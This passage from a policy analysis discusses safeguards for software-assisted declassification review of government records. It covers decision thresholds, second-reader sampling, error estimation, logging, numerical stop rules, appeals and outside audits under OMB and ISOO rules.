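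Under this rule, the State Department's thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90 would be right if a wrongful release were ten times as bad as a wrongful withholding, and reading a cable were a tenth as bad as a wrongful withholding. The department seems to have chosen the thresholds to reach a target error rate, so it may never have considered how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful withholding. Many officials would probably say that ten times is too low for an informant's name and too high for old diplomatic gossip.

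### Second readers and referrals

A second reader adds little protection if the agency uses one only on a sample. If the second reader also caught 80 per cent of sensitive records, they would find eight of the ten that the first reader missed in the 10 per cent sample. They could find about 40 by reading 8,600 other releases instead.

Two independent readings of the same sample can help estimate how many sensitive records reviewers miss. Suppose each reader finds 40 sensitive records, and 32 records appear in both sets. The second reader found 32 of the first reader's 40, which suggests a catch rate of 80 per cent, so the sample probably contains 40 / 0.8 = 50 sensitive records. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The estimate of sensitive records will be too low if both readers miss the same kinds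 of record, because their finds will overlap more. With 38 records in common, for example, it would fall to about 42.

Referral lets people with different knowledge review a record, but only if somebody sends it to them. A low score may mean only that the agency itself has nothing to protect in the record, so the check for other agencies' information has to cover every record, including those the software would release. A keyword search for agency names is an easy first step, but it will miss intelligence reporting that does not name its source.

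If an agency discovers whole groups of records that it inadvertently failed to review, the executive order lets the agency head, after consulting ISOO's director, delay their automatic declassification for up to three years from the discovery. The order has no rule on whether screening by software counts as review, so an agency could not safely rely on this extension for cables that its model had scored wrongly.

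### Logs and stop rules

A good log lets an agency find every record affected by a mistake. For each decision, it should include the software version, the score and threshold, the edition of the guide in force, and the name and decision of any reviewer. If staff discover that one version missed a certain kind of record, they can recall every unpublished record that version cleared. The executive order already requires people who apply classification markings to identify themselves on each document, and agencies could apply the same principle to releases that software recommends. Coyle similarly argues that people must be able to trace an AI tool's steps to find and correct its errors.

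Under a stop rule, an agency decides in advance what result will halt releases. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, but without a numerical threshold an agency could explain away a poor result. Suppose an agency will tolerate an elusion rate of 0.1 per cent and has reviewers check 8,600 releases. At that rate, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of sensitive records would find about seven. The agency could stop if they find 13 or more. A batch exactly at the limit would trigger the rule by chance only about one time in 40, but the invented batch, in which reviewers would expect to find 40 sensitive records, would almost certainly trigger it.

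The rule for halting releases needs a large enough sample. If reviewers checked only 500 releases from the invented batch, they would have about a one in ten chance of finding no errors. The rule should also account for severity, so that a single missed reference to an informant halts releases even if the total number of errors is low. Before releases restart, staff need to look for similar records in the rest of the batch and test the corrected software on a new sample.

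### Appeals and outside audit

Under OMB's memorandum, an agency can use its existing appeals process for decisions made with high-impact AI. An appeal can correct a wrongful withholding, so this would be enough for a requester who can see the redaction and wait for a decision. It would do little for someone whose address the agency has already published, because the appeal would come after the release.

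Many cases reach the declassification appeals panel only because an agency missed a deadline, so faster first decisions could reduce the panel's workload. Under the August 2026 reforms, ISOO explains, the panel will vote on whether to send such cases back to the agency for a decision. An agency that used software to clear them might only end up refusing requests hastily instead of late. The executive order also lets an agency decline a new review if it reviewed the same information within the past two years. If the agency counted a review done only by software, a requester might have to go straight to the panel without anyone at the agency having read the record.

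The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge a classification they believe is wrong, guarantees them an impartial review and protects them from retribution. This applies to information wrongly left unclassified as well as information wrongly classified. A reviewer who thinks the software keeps making the same mistake can therefore raise it formally without a supervisor's approval, although the order does not provide time for doing so.

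An outside audit can look for mistakes that nobody has reported. The independent reviewer in OMB's memorandum works for the agency whose impact assessment they examine, and does not check a fresh sample of records. ISOO is better placed to test declassification software because it can oversee agencies' work across the government and, for its 2006 audit, had people read more than 1,300 disputed records. Its director can also require an agency to declassify information classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the president. The National Declassification Center has a separate duty to support quality assurance.

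Outside auditors would need to run blind checks on random samples of releases and refusals to measure how often records are wrongly released or wrongly withheld. Neither ISOO's March notice nor OMB's memorandum requires such an audit.
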